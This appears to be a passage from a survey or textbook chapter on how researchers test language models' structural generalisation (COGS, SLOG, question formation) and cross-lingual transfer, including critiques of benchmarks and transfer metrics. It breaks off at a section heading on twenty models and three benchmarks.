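Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the". In the training item, x1 is the eating event. Emma is the agent (the one who acts) and the cake is the theme (the thing affected). The "nmod.on" part means that the cake is on the table.

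In the training sentences, phrases like "the cake on the table" appear only as objects. The held-out sentence uses one as the subject. The training data includes simple subjects, and it includes nouns followed by "on the table", but it never combines the two.

Most of COGS tests lexical generalisation, which is easier. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the model must then interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". The sentence structure is familiar, and only the word's role is new. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares lexical generalisation to filling fixed templates.

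Of the 21 kinds of held-out sentence, 18 are lexical. The three structural kinds are modified subjects, like the burning cake, and two forms of deeper embedding. The first form nests clauses. Training sentences have up to two embedded clauses, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and test sentences have three to twelve. The second form stacks phrases, as in "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor".

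Kim and Linzen trained three small networks, each with about 10 million parameters, on only 24,155 examples. The networks produced exactly the right logical form for 96–99% of new sentences of the kinds seen in training, but for only 16–35% of the held-out kinds. Accuracy on the structural cases was zero or close to it. Making one of the networks five times larger did not help.

A model can score well on COGS overall while failing every structural case. COGS has 18 lexical cases and 3 structural ones, so a model that solves only the lexical ones scores 86%. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists T5, a pretrained text-to-text model, as scoring 83% overall but 0% on modified subjects, 0% on nested clauses and 9% on stacked phrases.

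### SLOG

To examine structure more thoroughly, Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023), in *SLOG*, extended COGS to 17 structural cases with 1,000 test sentences each. They fall into four groups:

| What is new | Training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of embedding | Up to two levels, and four | Three levels, and five to twelve |
| Position of a modified phrase | Noah saw the cat that froze | The cat that froze smiled |
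| Position of a gap | Emma met the boy that Liam liked | Emma met the boy that Liam gave a cake to |
| Type of question | What did the girl see? Liam said that the girl saw a bird | What did Liam say that the girl found? |

A gap is the place where a reader mentally puts a phrase that appears elsewhere in the sentence. In "the boy that Liam liked", for example, "the boy" fills the gap after "liked".

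A Transformer trained from scratch scored 27.1%, T5 40.6% and the original LLaMA 40.1%. The AM-Parser, which predicts how each word can combine with others and then applies hand-written rules, scored 70.8%. But its built-in grammar helped only with the structures its designers had allowed for. It failed on every question like "What did Liam say that the girl found?", because the version in the study could not represent the crossing links between words in these questions.

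The pretrained models did better when a modified phrase did not separate a verb from another phrase that belonged to it:

| Sentence | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat | 50.5% | 75.5% |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish | 9.7% | 36.3% |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish | 0.8% | 28.9% |

In "A cat on the mat froze", the models often identified the mat as what froze. BERT made a similar mistake on HANS with "The doctor near the actor danced". Distance may not be the only cause. In the two easier kinds of sentence, the modified phrase comes at the end, as it does in a training sentence like "Noah ate the cake on the plate".

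Deeper embedding also makes the logical form longer, so a failure could come from either depth or length. Li and colleagues separated the two by checking whether the correct output was longer than any in training. When it was, T5 and LLaMA got nothing right. When it was not, they still had trouble with the new depths:

| Embedding of five to twelve levels, output within the training length | T5 | LLaMA |
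|---|---|---|
| Stacked phrases | 37.0% | 46.0% |
| Nested "that" clauses | 17.7% | 40.2% |
| Centre embedding | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Centre embedding puts one clause inside another, as in "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". People rarely go beyond two levels, so failure at twelve levels has little practical importance. The held-out sentences with three levels are a fairer test, because the models were trained on sentences with four levels. T5 scored 64.1% on the three-level sentences and LLaMA scored 50.7%.

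### Later results on SLOG

The scores for T5 and LLaMA are from 2023 and do not describe current large models. Later researchers have tried other training methods and model designs. For example, *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) further pretrained T5 to change the structure of sentences. Two forms of this training raised accuracy on centre embedding of five or more levels by 8 and 14 points on a version of SLOG without variables.

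Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, trained a network of about 81,000 parameters on top of an unchanged BERT model. The network scored 67.3%, close to the AM-Parser, but learned its rules for combining words from the data. Its score of 41.4% on questions with modified phrases shows how misleading an intermediate score can be. When Wei divided the 1,000 questions into ten grammatical patterns, the network had answered all of the questions correctly in six patterns and none in the other four.

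SLOG's training data include simple questions, such as "What did Emma see?", as well as relative clauses attached to objects. Wei is therefore mistaken in attributing the failures on questions to a training set that contains none. The explanation would have to be narrower, for example that the training set has no questions about the object of a verb like "give". Any claim about structural generalisation depends on knowing which structures the training data contain.

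### Two rules for forming a question

SLOG tests whether a model can combine parts it has seen. The question-formation test instead asks which of two rules a model learns when both fit its training data. The model turns statements into yes-or-no questions, and training includes pairs like these:

- The actor has praised the director → Has the actor praised the director?
- The actor has praised the director who can sing → Has the actor praised the director who can sing?

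One possible rule is to move the first auxiliary, a helping verb such as "has" or "can", to the front. Another is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. In both training pairs, the first auxiliary belongs to the main clause, so the two rules give the same result. They differ when a relative clause comes before the main verb. For "The actor who can sing has praised the director", they give:

| Rule | Question |
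|---|---|
| Move the first auxiliary | Can the actor who sing has praised the director? |
| Move the main-clause auxiliary | Has the actor who can sing praised the director? |

English follows the main-clause rule, which requires some representation of how the clauses fit together, while the other rule requires only a scan from left to right. The first word of the model's output shows which rule it has followed.

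*Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) used the test to compare network designs trained from scratch. Many design choices affected how the networks generalised, but only a tree-shaped architecture consistently favoured rules based on sentence structure, both here and on a second grammatical task. Mueller and colleagues later found that pretrained models such as T5 did learn the structural rule after fine-tuning, while the same kind of model without pretraining did not. In a further study, they put the examples in the prompt rather than fine-tuning on them. Results varied widely between models, and the content of the pretraining data explained more of the variation than model size did.

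Moving the first auxiliary is consistent with the training data, so the test measures a model's preference between rules. In a pretrained model, that preference may come from ordinary text, which contains questions that only the main-clause rule could produce.

### Combining known transformations

A model might learn several transformations separately and still be unable to combine them. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, tested this with ten single transformations and eight pairs, applied one after the other. One pair turns an active sentence into a passive and then into a question:

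1. The baker took the muffin away
2. The muffin was taken away by the baker
3. Was the muffin taken away by the baker?

The language model DeepSeek-V3 generated about 19,100 examples of single transformations and 3,900 of pairs. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama3-8B with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. Each prompt named a transformation or pair by its letters, such as "A+C". For the main test, they withheld two pairs from training and asked the model to apply them.

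| Task | Exact match | Word overlap of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One transformation | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Familiar pair | 0.0% | 87.0% |
| Familiar pair, with the intermediate sentence | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| New pair | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| New pair, with the intermediate sentence | 4.9% | 9.9% |

The fall from 82.7% to 4.9% is the best evidence that the model could not combine transformations freely. The other figures are harder to interpret. A score of exactly zero on familiar pairs is strange for a model that does so well on single transformations, and the output may not have been in the form the scorer expected. For instance, the model was trained on both the intermediate and final sentences, so it may have output both.

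Word overlap is too lenient a measure to show whether a model has generalised, because it ignores word order. "The muffin was taken away by the baker" contains the same words as "Was the muffin taken away by the baker?" If the scorer ignores capitals and punctuation, a model that formed the passive but didn't turn it into a question would get full credit.

Some of the expected answers are also poor English. One pair turns "The student from the university wrote the essay" into "The essay was written from the university by the student". A model that wrote a more natural sentence would fail the exact-match test. The results therefore measure how well a model follows these particular labelled operations more than how well it handles grammar in general, especially since Llama3 has surely already read many passive questions.

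Chen and colleagues also studied how sensitivity to structure develops during pretraining, using versions of Pythia-410M, a small model, saved during training. For each sentence and its transformed version, they averaged the last-layer activations over all the words and measured the distance between the two averages. The distance grew throughout training and rose sharply around step 64,000 of 143,000. Different transformations also shifted the activations in increasingly distinct directions.

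This shows that the model came to represent the two versions more differently, but not that it could perform or understand the transformation. Many of the transformations add or remove words, which would change the average even in a model with no grasp of structure. Comparing these transformations with lexical rewrites of similar size would help isolate the effect of grammar.

The paper is also inconsistent, first relating the growing distance to better next-word prediction and then concluding that it correlates with reasoning and not with prediction. The second conclusion is hard to support because Pythia-410M improved little on the reasoning tasks.

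### Held-out structures in the pretraining data

A construction left out of the fine-tuning data can still appear in a model's pretraining data, since sentences like "The cake on the table burned" are common in English text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a pretrained model's success on SLOG could come from this earlier exposure rather than an ability to combine familiar parts.

One solution is to train from scratch, as Kim and Linzen did, and as Wu and colleagues did in their main experiments for this reason. This gives full control over the training data, but the results apply to small models that have seen nothing but artificial sentences. Another solution is to test structures that hardly occur in real text. Li and colleagues suggest centre embedding beyond three levels, which corpus studies have found to be very rare.

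Prior exposure to a sentence structure in pretraining casts much more doubt on a model's successes than on its failures. T5 scored 0.8% on sentences like "A cat on a mat ate a fish" even though its pretraining data must have contained many modified subjects, so this exposure evidently did not give it the skill that the test required. But the exposure also makes it less likely that T5 failed because the English structure was new to it, whereas the logical form it had to write was unfamiliar.

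### Errors caused by the output format

COGS requires an exact string of symbols, even though changing the variable names in a logical form or the order of statements joined by "AND" doesn't affect its meaning. Plain exact match counts these differences as errors. For their main SLOG results, Li and colleagues avoided this by sorting the statements alphabetically and renumbering the variables before comparing.

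The format can also make the task harder to learn, and more tolerant scoring cannot fix that. Wu and colleagues changed COGS in several ways to measure this effect. In one experiment, they deleted the "x" and the underscore before every variable number. This raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on one lexical case but did not significantly improve its accuracy on the structural cases.

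Deeper embedding was difficult for a different reason. Variables are numbered by word position, so long test sentences need numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined training examples into longer ones, which introduced the higher numbers without adding deeper structures. Accuracy on deep embedding then rose greatly.

Kim and Linzen had argued that new variable numbers were not the main cause, since only 0.5% of the errors on deep embedding had the right structure with the wrong numbers. In 90.3% of the errors, the model ended its output too soon. This is compatible with difficulty handling length, which the longer training examples also address. SLOG's results suggest that depth still matters, because T5 and LLaMA failed on many deeply embedded sentences whose outputs were no longer than those in training.

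Modified subjects are the hardest case to assess. In COGS, a phrase like "on the table" always comes late in the training sentences, so its variables have fairly high numbers. Wu and colleagues tried to break this link by moving some modified objects to the front of the sentence and inserting "um" at random. The Transformer's accuracy on modified subjects rose from 0% to 20.5%.

Adding sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" to the training data raised the score to as much as 82.7%. But the subject in those sentences has a modifier, and the highest-scoring version marked that modifier with the same "nmod" symbol as "on the table" in the logical form. The model had thus been trained on examples very close to the structure it was supposed to generalise to, so the 20.5% is better evidence of what the format alone had concealed.

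Wu and colleagues also question whether the original task is fair. A learner that sees modified phrases only as objects could reasonably conclude that they cannot be subjects, since languages often treat the two positions differently. SLOG partly addresses this by adding 200 standalone phrases to the training data, half of them like "the cat on the table". These show that a modified phrase can occur outside the object position and can have low variable numbers, but T5 still failed on almost all modified subjects.

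ReCOGS, the revised test, combines many of these changes. It gives variables random numbers and accepts any logical form with the right meaning. On modified subjects, the Transformer scored 4.5% and an older type of network, the LSTM, scored 13.4%. The format therefore caused some of the zeros on COGS, but the structural problem remained hard for models trained from scratch even after the format was corrected.

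## Ways of testing a model in another language

Researchers who generate sentences from a small grammar, as for COGS and SLOG, can withhold one construction and keep everything else the same. But translating a sentence changes its words, often their order and sometimes the script, so an experimenter has to choose carefully which other parts of the test to keep fixed.

The source language is the one in which a model mainly learned a skill or fact, and the target language is the one in which researchers test it. Cross-lingual transfer is the carrying over of the skill or fact from one to the other. There are four common ways to test for it:

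| Design | Held fixed | Varies | What a low score could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune in one language, test in another | Task and labels | Language of the test texts | The skill did not carry over, the model knows the language poorly, or the new texts are harder |
| Ask the same question in many languages | Problem and correct answer | Language of the whole question | The model misread the question, reasons or writes worse in that language, or received a bad translation |
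| Ask for a fact documented only in another language | The fact | Language of the question | The model never learned the fact, or can't retrieve it from this language |
| Supply the evidence in another language | Question, correct answer and output language | Language of the passage | The model missed something in the passage, or worded a good answer differently |

### Fine-tuning in English and testing elsewhere

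In *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) turned natural language inference into a cross-lingual test. They took 250 new sentences from each of ten English text sources to use as premises. For each premise, workers wrote one hypothesis that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither, which gave 7,500 pairs. Professional translators then translated the pairs into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Urdu, and the researchers copied the English labels to the translations.

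The systems of the time needed translated text to work in a second language. In one approach, an English encoder turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier learned to label pairs of these lists. A second encoder, such as one for Spanish, learned from translated sentence pairs to produce nearly the same list for a Spanish sentence as the English encoder produced for its translation. The English classifier could then label pairs of Spanish sentences. *XNLI*'s best system of this type scored 73.7% in English, 67.7% in German and 65.8% in Chinese, according to *Learning Cross-Lingual Sentence Representations via a Multi-task Dual-Encoder Model* (2018).

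Conneau and colleagues also tried two methods that use machine translation, and both remain standard comparisons. Translate-train translates the training data into the target language, while translate-test translates each test item into the training language. Translate-test gave the best results in 2018.

Two bilingual annotators labelled samples of 100 items to check that the labels still applied after translation. They matched the original label for 85% of the English items and 83% of the French ones. This suggests that translation into French changed few labels, although samples of this size could miss a difference of several points. It is not evidence about Swahili or Urdu.

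The translations also preserved a surface cue. In every language, a word for "no", "not" or "never" was among the two best predictors of a contradiction. A model that learned in English to answer "contradiction" whenever a negation appeared could therefore transfer well to Thai on XNLI by using the same shortcut, provided it connected the two languages' negative words.

Multilingual BERT removed the need for translated sentence pairs by pretraining a single model on separate texts in 104 languages. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fine-tuned it for a task in one language and found that it could often do the task in another, even one with a different script. Transfer worked best between languages with similar grammar. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested the model on five tasks covering 39 languages and found it competitive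 with the best published methods on each. Andrenšek, Koloski and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and explaining training strategies for zero-shot cross-lingual news sentiment analysis*, found that similar content and text structure can matter as much as similar grammar.

*XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark that combines nine tasks and 40 languages, and includes XNLI and PAWS-X, a multilingual version of the PAWS word-order test. *XTREME-R* (2021) explains that developers may pretrain on any multilingual text but fine-tune only on English. Hu and colleagues found that models matched people on many of the tasks in English but did considerably worse in other languages, particularly on syntactic tasks and on finding matching sentences.

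The loss could be large in sentiment classification too. In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Crosslingual Transfer* (2020), a model fine-tuned in English to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews had an accuracy of 64.5% in English, 49.6% in German and 47.3% in French. Eight-shot training on a small sample of German reviews raised the German score only to 53.3%. Part of the difference may arise because customers in different countries may not mean the same thing by three stars.

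### A new language and a new kind of text

In *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Sentiment Classification under Distribution Shift*, De Raedt, Bitew and colleagues (2023) changed the texts being classified, whereas the GPT-2 experiment on film reviews changed only the prompt. They trained classifiers on English film reviews from the same IMDb collection, then tested them on texts that differed in language, subject or both. The test texts were film reviews, Amazon product reviews, restaurant reviews and tweets, in 13 languages overall, with equal numbers of positive and negative items.

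They fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT (multilingual BERT) and XLM-R. For a third, LaBSE, they kept the pretrained model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The table gives accuracy in English and, after the slash, the average over the other languages:

| Test texts | LaBSE | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 85.0 / 84.9 | 89.5 / 80.8 | 92.4 / 88.4 |
| Amazon | 66.3 / 71.9 | 79.3 / 72.2 | 86.3 / 85.0 |
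| Restaurants | 72.7 / 74.1 | 80.2 / 69.6 | 86.0 / 79.2 |
| Tweets | 76.3 / 67.8 | 75.9 / 62.8 | 84.3 / 69.2 |

The loss from changing both language and domain can be larger or smaller than the sum of the losses from changing each alone. XLM-R lost 4.0 points when film reviews changed language and 8.1 points when English film reviews were replaced with English tweets. These losses add up to about 12 points, but XLM-R lost 23 on tweets in other languages. For Amazon reviews, adding the two losses gives about 10 points, but the actual loss was 7.

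Differences in the texts may explain much of this. ChatGPT translated the film reviews from English, so every language has the same reviews. The tweets and the other reviews are different texts in each language, and the set of languages also changes from row to row. Strictly, a cross-lingual gap is source-language accuracy minus target-language accuracy on the same items, so a difference in accuracy between English and French tweets isn't one. LaBSE even did better on non-English Amazon reviews than on English ones.

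Translate-test helps to separate the two causes because all the test text is then in English. It raised mBERT's accuracy on foreign restaurant reviews from 69.6% to 78.9%, close to its 80.2% on English ones, so most of the original gap probably came from mBERT's weakness in the other languages. For XLM-R on tweets, translation raised accuracy only from 69.2% to 71.7%, still far below the 84.3% for English tweets. Either the foreign tweets were harder to classify, or the translations lost slang and irony that carried the sentiment.

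De Raedt and colleagues also tested whether better English training data would help in other languages. They used counterfactual reviews, which people made by editing English reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. "A dull film by Spielberg" might become "a gripping film by Spielberg". The director's name then occurs with both labels, so the model cannot use it as a cue.

Replacing half of the roughly 3,400 training reviews with counterfactuals improved accuracy on all three new kinds of text. Without any translation, LaBSE's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 82.9% on foreign Amazon reviews, and XLM-R's rose from 69.2% to 75.9% on foreign tweets. XLM-R gained only 0.7 points on foreign Amazon reviews, where it was already at 85.0%. The people who edited the reviews worked only in English, so the models must have been applying unhelpful English cues to other languages.

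Having ChatGPT summarise the training reviews and the translated test texts produced some of the study's best results. On foreign-language restaurant reviews, it raised XLM-R's score from 81.5% with translation alone to 90.2%. But in writing a summary like "Standard food, unfriendly manager", ChatGPT has already picked out the opinion, so the higher score is partly due to ChatGPT.

How much performance drops on a new language also depends heavily on the pretrained model. Waldis and Gurevych (2023), in *Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts*, used Amazon reviews in four languages and three product groups, and withheld either one language or one product group from fine-tuning. BERT's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 87.0 without a shift, 84.4 on a new product group and 77.7 on a new language. DeBERTa-v3, a later model, scored 92.1, 90.9 and 91.3 in the same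 three conditions.

None of these sentiment tests requires much grammar, since a model that treats "schlecht" and "bad" as near-equivalents could still succeed by counting words.

### Preference training in English

Developers fine-tune many chat models partly by preference training, in which they show the model pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the better one. Most published preference data are in English, so it matters whether the training also changes the model's answers in other languages.

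In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained multilingual models on English pairs of toxic and harmless text. The probability that mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) would continue a prompt with toxic text fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. Other models showed the same effect, which was stronger for languages whose sentences the model could match well with their English translations.

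The models in Li, Yong and Bach's study learned to avoid toxic text, which may transfer between languages more easily than a new skill. If a model represents insults in different languages in similar ways, it can become less toxic in those languages by suppressing a group of related words. Li, Yong and Bach contrast their result with earlier studies of other safety tasks, which found only limited transfer. The toxicity scores also depend on how well the automatic scorer recognises abuse in each language.

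### What zero-shot transfer no longer shows

Researchers call all these English-only experiments "zero-shot cross-lingual transfer", meaning that the model received no labelled examples of the task in the target language. It may have received thousands in English, so the term is looser here than in zero-shot prompting.

*Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes the usual reasoning for testing a model in another language. A model learns Japanese and English from a multilingual web crawl, then learns from English reviews to tell praise from criticism. If it can classify Japanese reviews, it must have combined its knowledge of Japanese with a skill it learned in English.

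A model fine-tuned to classify English reviews may score well on Japanese reviews whether or not it carried a skill over from English. A large web crawl contains Japanese reviews, many of them next to a star rating or a sentence recommending the product. A model that predicts such text well has already learned something about Japanese praise and criticism, so the English fine-tuning may have taught it little more than which two labels to use.

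Elshabrawy, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* that their best model handled new tasks in languages absent from its fine-tuning data, provided those languages had been in its pretraining data. They also note that the pretraining data of some larger models in their comparison is undisclosed and could include the test items.

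Testing a model in a language absent from pretraining would give stronger evidence of transfer. According to *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021), transfer can succeed even then, with a few adjustments to the model. Such a language is hard to find for a current commercial model. Developers also usually fine-tune these models in many languages, so there may be no English-only stage to transfer from. In that case, a gap between English and Japanese performance still shows how well the model serves Japanese users, but not where it learned the skill.

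### The same question in many languages

Researchers can test models that answer questions directly on a parallel test set, without fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues built MGSM in 2022 by having people translate 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into ten languages. In 2025, Xuan and colleagues released MMLU-ProX, a translation of a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, produced by language models and checked by experts. The smaller "Lite" version of MMLU-ProX covers 28 languages besides English.

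A mathematics problem has the same numerical answer in Bengali as in English, and a multiple-choice question has the same correct letter, so the scorer doesn't have to recognise a correct sentence in 29 languages. Each problem also serves as its own control, because if a model solves it in English but not in Swahili, the difficulty of the arithmetic doesn't explain the failure.

A model may score lower on a problem in Swahili for several reasons, because it has to understand the problem, reason through it and write an answer in that language. It may understand every sentence but lose track of the calculation when it reasons in Swahili. An experimenter can check this by giving the problem in Swahili and asking for the reasoning in English. If the score recovers, the model was able to understand the problem.

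The choice of English as the source language is partly a convention. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) follow it in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* for a corrected version of MGSM and for MMLU-ProX-Lite. They acknowledge that large models have no clean separation between training and test data, but justify the choice by the tests' focus on reasoning and general concepts. A model could have learned to add from text in any language, so these tests compare performance between languages more than they show whether a skill learned in one transfers to another.

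### Facts from articles in only one language

Testing factual knowledge offers a better chance of identifying the source. For ECLeKTic, Goldman and colleagues (2025) found Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language and wrote questions about their contents. People then checked translations of each question and answer into eleven other languages. The model must answer from memory, without seeing the article. As Bajpai and colleagues point out, the source language is always that of the original article, so it changes from question to question.

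Suppose only the German Wikipedia has an article on a small film festival, and the question is who won its first prize. Asking in German and in Hindi can have four outcomes:

| German | Hindi | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | The model learned the fact and can use it in both languages |
| right | wrong | The fact did not carry over, or the Hindi question is unclear |
| wrong | wrong | The model probably never learned the fact |
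| wrong | right | A lucky guess, or a Hindi source for the fact |

When a model is asked the same questions in German and Hindi, only the questions it can answer in German test whether its knowledge transfers to Hindi. A low overall score in Hindi could mean that the model doesn't know the answers in either language, for example because the questions are about an obscure festival, so researchers have to check the German answers too.

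A correct answer in Hindi may not show transfer, because the model may have learned the fact from Hindi text. A Hindi newspaper may have reported the prize even if Hindi Wikipedia had no article about it. Someone may also have written a Hindi article after the researchers chose the question, or a developer may have translated German pages to obtain more Hindi training text. Each would make the model look better at transfer than it is. These possibilities are less likely for obscure local subjects, which is the advantage of starting from articles that exist in only one language.

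### Changing only the language of the evidence

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, gave models an article to read and changed only the language of the article. The questions, the reference answers and the models' own answers were always in English. This removes a weakness of the parallel test sets, because a model that understands Aymara but writes it badly loses nothing.

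The articles come from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators work in many languages that other test sets leave out. The main test used 150 articles in 18 languages and five models. For the main result, the researchers used questions that a language model wrote from the English articles. These questions were meant to require readers to make inferences, combine information from several paragraphs or understand the author's purpose. The researchers scored answers by token F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

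The raw gap for a language is the average score with English articles minus the average score with articles in that language. To estimate how much of it comes merely from leaving English, da Silva and Eicher used Portuguese as a baseline, since it is a widely used language with plentiful digital text. The net gap subtracts the Portuguese gap:

net gap = (English − target) − (English − Portuguese) = Portuguese − target

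The average score was 0.456 with English articles and 0.395 with Portuguese ones, a raw gap of 0.061. The average raw gap across the 16 other languages was 0.077, so the net gap, the difference between the two, is only 0.016. The researchers' headline figure of 0.078 is almost the same as the 0.077 average, but they gave more weight to languages with more answers.

| Model | Raw gap | Net gap |
|---|---|---|
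| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.101 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.078 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.062 | 0.012 |

Almost four fifths of the average raw gap is thus already present in Portuguese, which these models handle well. The scoring method is a likely reason. A model given the English article can copy phrases that also occur in the reference answer, while one given the Portuguese article has to generate its own English wording. If the reference is "the actor praised the director" and the model writes "the performer commended the director", only one content word in three matches, although the answer is right.

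The results for easier questions fit this explanation. The raw gap was 0.242 for questions whose answer is a phrase from the English article, but only 0.044 for questions about the author's purpose. If the models mainly had trouble understanding the other languages, one would expect the gap to be at least as large for the harder questions. Claude Sonnet 5 also had the highest English score and the largest raw gap, as a model that quotes closely would. da Silva and Eicher report that measures of similar meaning reduced the penalty for different wording but did not remove the pattern.

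The net gap avoids most of this problem because neither the Portuguese nor the Aymara article contains the English phrases. Its size does depend on the baseline language, however. The models scored higher with Swahili articles than with Portuguese ones, so a Swahili baseline would roughly double the average net gap, to about 0.03. Da Silva and Eicher therefore call Portuguese an empirical baseline, not a neutral one.

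The net gap also varied widely between languages. It was 0.059 for Ayacucho Quechua, 0.048 for Aymara and 0.043 for Fon, a West African language, but −0.016 for Swahili. Gaps tended to be larger for languages with fewer digital resources, with a rank correlation of −0.59 over 16 languages. The order of the languages was similar on texts from FLORES-200, a translation test set, so it is less likely that religious articles alone produced this order.

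Even these gaps may understate the differences between languages, because the models could answer some questions without reading the article. In a check on 36 questions with four of the models, the average score without an article was 0.285. The English article added 0.147 to this, the Portuguese one 0.087 and the Fon one 0.006. The models therefore gained more than half as much from Portuguese as from English, and almost nothing from Fon. The sample is small and the Portuguese figure has the same wording problem, but the result for Fon suggests a serious failure to understand the text that is hard to see from total scores alone.

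Human judges also compared answers directly, without knowing which article the model had read. In 138 clear decisions, they preferred the answer from the better-resourced language 61.6% of the time. So the gap isn't only a matter of wording, although the judges agreed poorly with each other when rating single answers.

Because da Silva and Eicher compare averages, their main result doesn't show how many individual answers changed. They asked the same questions about nearly all versions of each article, so one could also use their data to measure consistency.

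### Translated and native questions

Most of these test sets were first written in English. Conneau and colleagues chose translation for XNLI because writing new items in each language would have introduced differences between groups of writers. With translated items, a lower score in Turkish can't be due to Turkish writers inventing harder sentences.

A drawback of translated tests is that their questions reflect what English-speaking writers thought to ask. An exam question about American law is still about American law after translation into Turkish, and a model may answer it from English sources while knowing little about law in Turkey. Translation can also hide cultural differences in the task itself. Conneau and colleagues cite a comparison in which people judged the sentiment of Arabic sentences differently from that of their English translations, mostly for cultural reasons. They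 acknowledge that XNLI cannot capture such differences.

INCLUDE, which Romanou and colleagues published in 2024, draws on almost 200,000 questions from local exams in 44 languages. Examiners wrote its Turkish questions for Turkish speakers, for example, so it measures something closer to what those speakers need from a model than a translated test does.

Scores are hard to compare across languages when each language has its own exams. If a model gets 70% in Turkish and 60% in Greek, the Greek exams may have been harder or may have asked more about local history. A low score could also reflect missing regional knowledge rather than poor Greek. Translating the Greek questions into English and asking them again would help to distinguish the two. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the knowledge, but if it succeeds, its difficulty was with the Greek.

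## Measuring how much performance carries over between languages

Suppose a model answers 60% of a parallel test set correctly in English and 48% in Swahili, and its successor gets 80% and 64%. Swahili accuracy has risen by 16 points, but the gap between the two languages has also grown, from 12 points to 16. For both models, Swahili accuracy is four fifths of English accuracy, so one could also conclude that transfer hasn't changed.

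### Four measures of transfer

Bajpai and colleagues compared the usual measures by writing them in terms of pass rates. For each question, S is the fraction of repeated attempts that a model gets right in the source language, and T is the fraction in the target language. E stands for the average over questions and target languages.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | E[T] | Share of right answers in the target language |
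| Cross-lingual gap | E[S − T] | Accuracy lost by leaving the source language |
| Transfer score | E[S·T] / E[S] | Of the questions answered correctly in the source language, the share also answered correctly in the target language |
| Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score | 2 ∫₀¹ E[T given S = s] ds | Average target pass rate if every source pass rate were equally common, times two |

The transfer score comes from *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), which also reports "overall success", E[S·T], the share of questions that a model gets right in both languages. The two measures can rank models differently. In the paper's tests from early 2025, GPT-4o had the highest transfer score (67.0%), but Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success (41.6%, against 38.8% for GPT-4o). Goldman and colleagues warn that even a model that knows few facts can get a perfect transfer score if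 it can recall those facts in every language.

Bajpai and colleagues proposed the HAT score to remove the influence of source accuracy. They measure how often the model succeeds in the target language on questions with a given source pass rate s, average this over all values of s from 0 to 1 with equal weight, and double the result. Under perfect transfer, the target pass rate always equals s, so the average is 1/2 and the score is 1, or 100%.

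To estimate it, they put each question to the model ten times in each language and fit a straight line through the origin, T = m·S. The HAT score is then the slope:

m = Σ s·t / Σ s²

where s and t are the measured pass rates for each question, with t averaged over the target languages.

Two invented models illustrate the measures. On every question, each model's pass rate in the target language is 80% of its pass rate in the source language. Source pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for model A and from 0.5 to 1 for model B, which is the stronger model.

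| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Target accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Cross-lingual gap | 10 points | 15 points |
| Transfer score | 53% | 62% |
| HAT score | 80% | 80% |

With a constant slope m, target accuracy is m·E[S] and the gap is (1 − m)·E[S], so both grow with source accuracy. B's higher source accuracy therefore makes it look better at transfer when measured by target accuracy, but worse when measured by the gap.

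A less obvious problem with the transfer score is that it can be below 1 even when transfer is perfect. In that case T equals S, and the formula becomes E[S²] / E[S]. If the pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this is (1/3) / (1/2), or 2/3. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time in both German and Hindi. After a right answer in German, it has a 50% chance of being right in Hindi, but it would have the same chance if asked again in German. The score is therefore lowered by inconsistency that is present within a single language, as if it were a failure of transfer.

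The HAT score is the transfer score divided by the value the transfer score would have under perfect transfer, since E[S·T] / E[S²] is the same slope m. For model A, the HAT score is 53% divided by 67%, or 80%.

### Twenty models on three benchmarks

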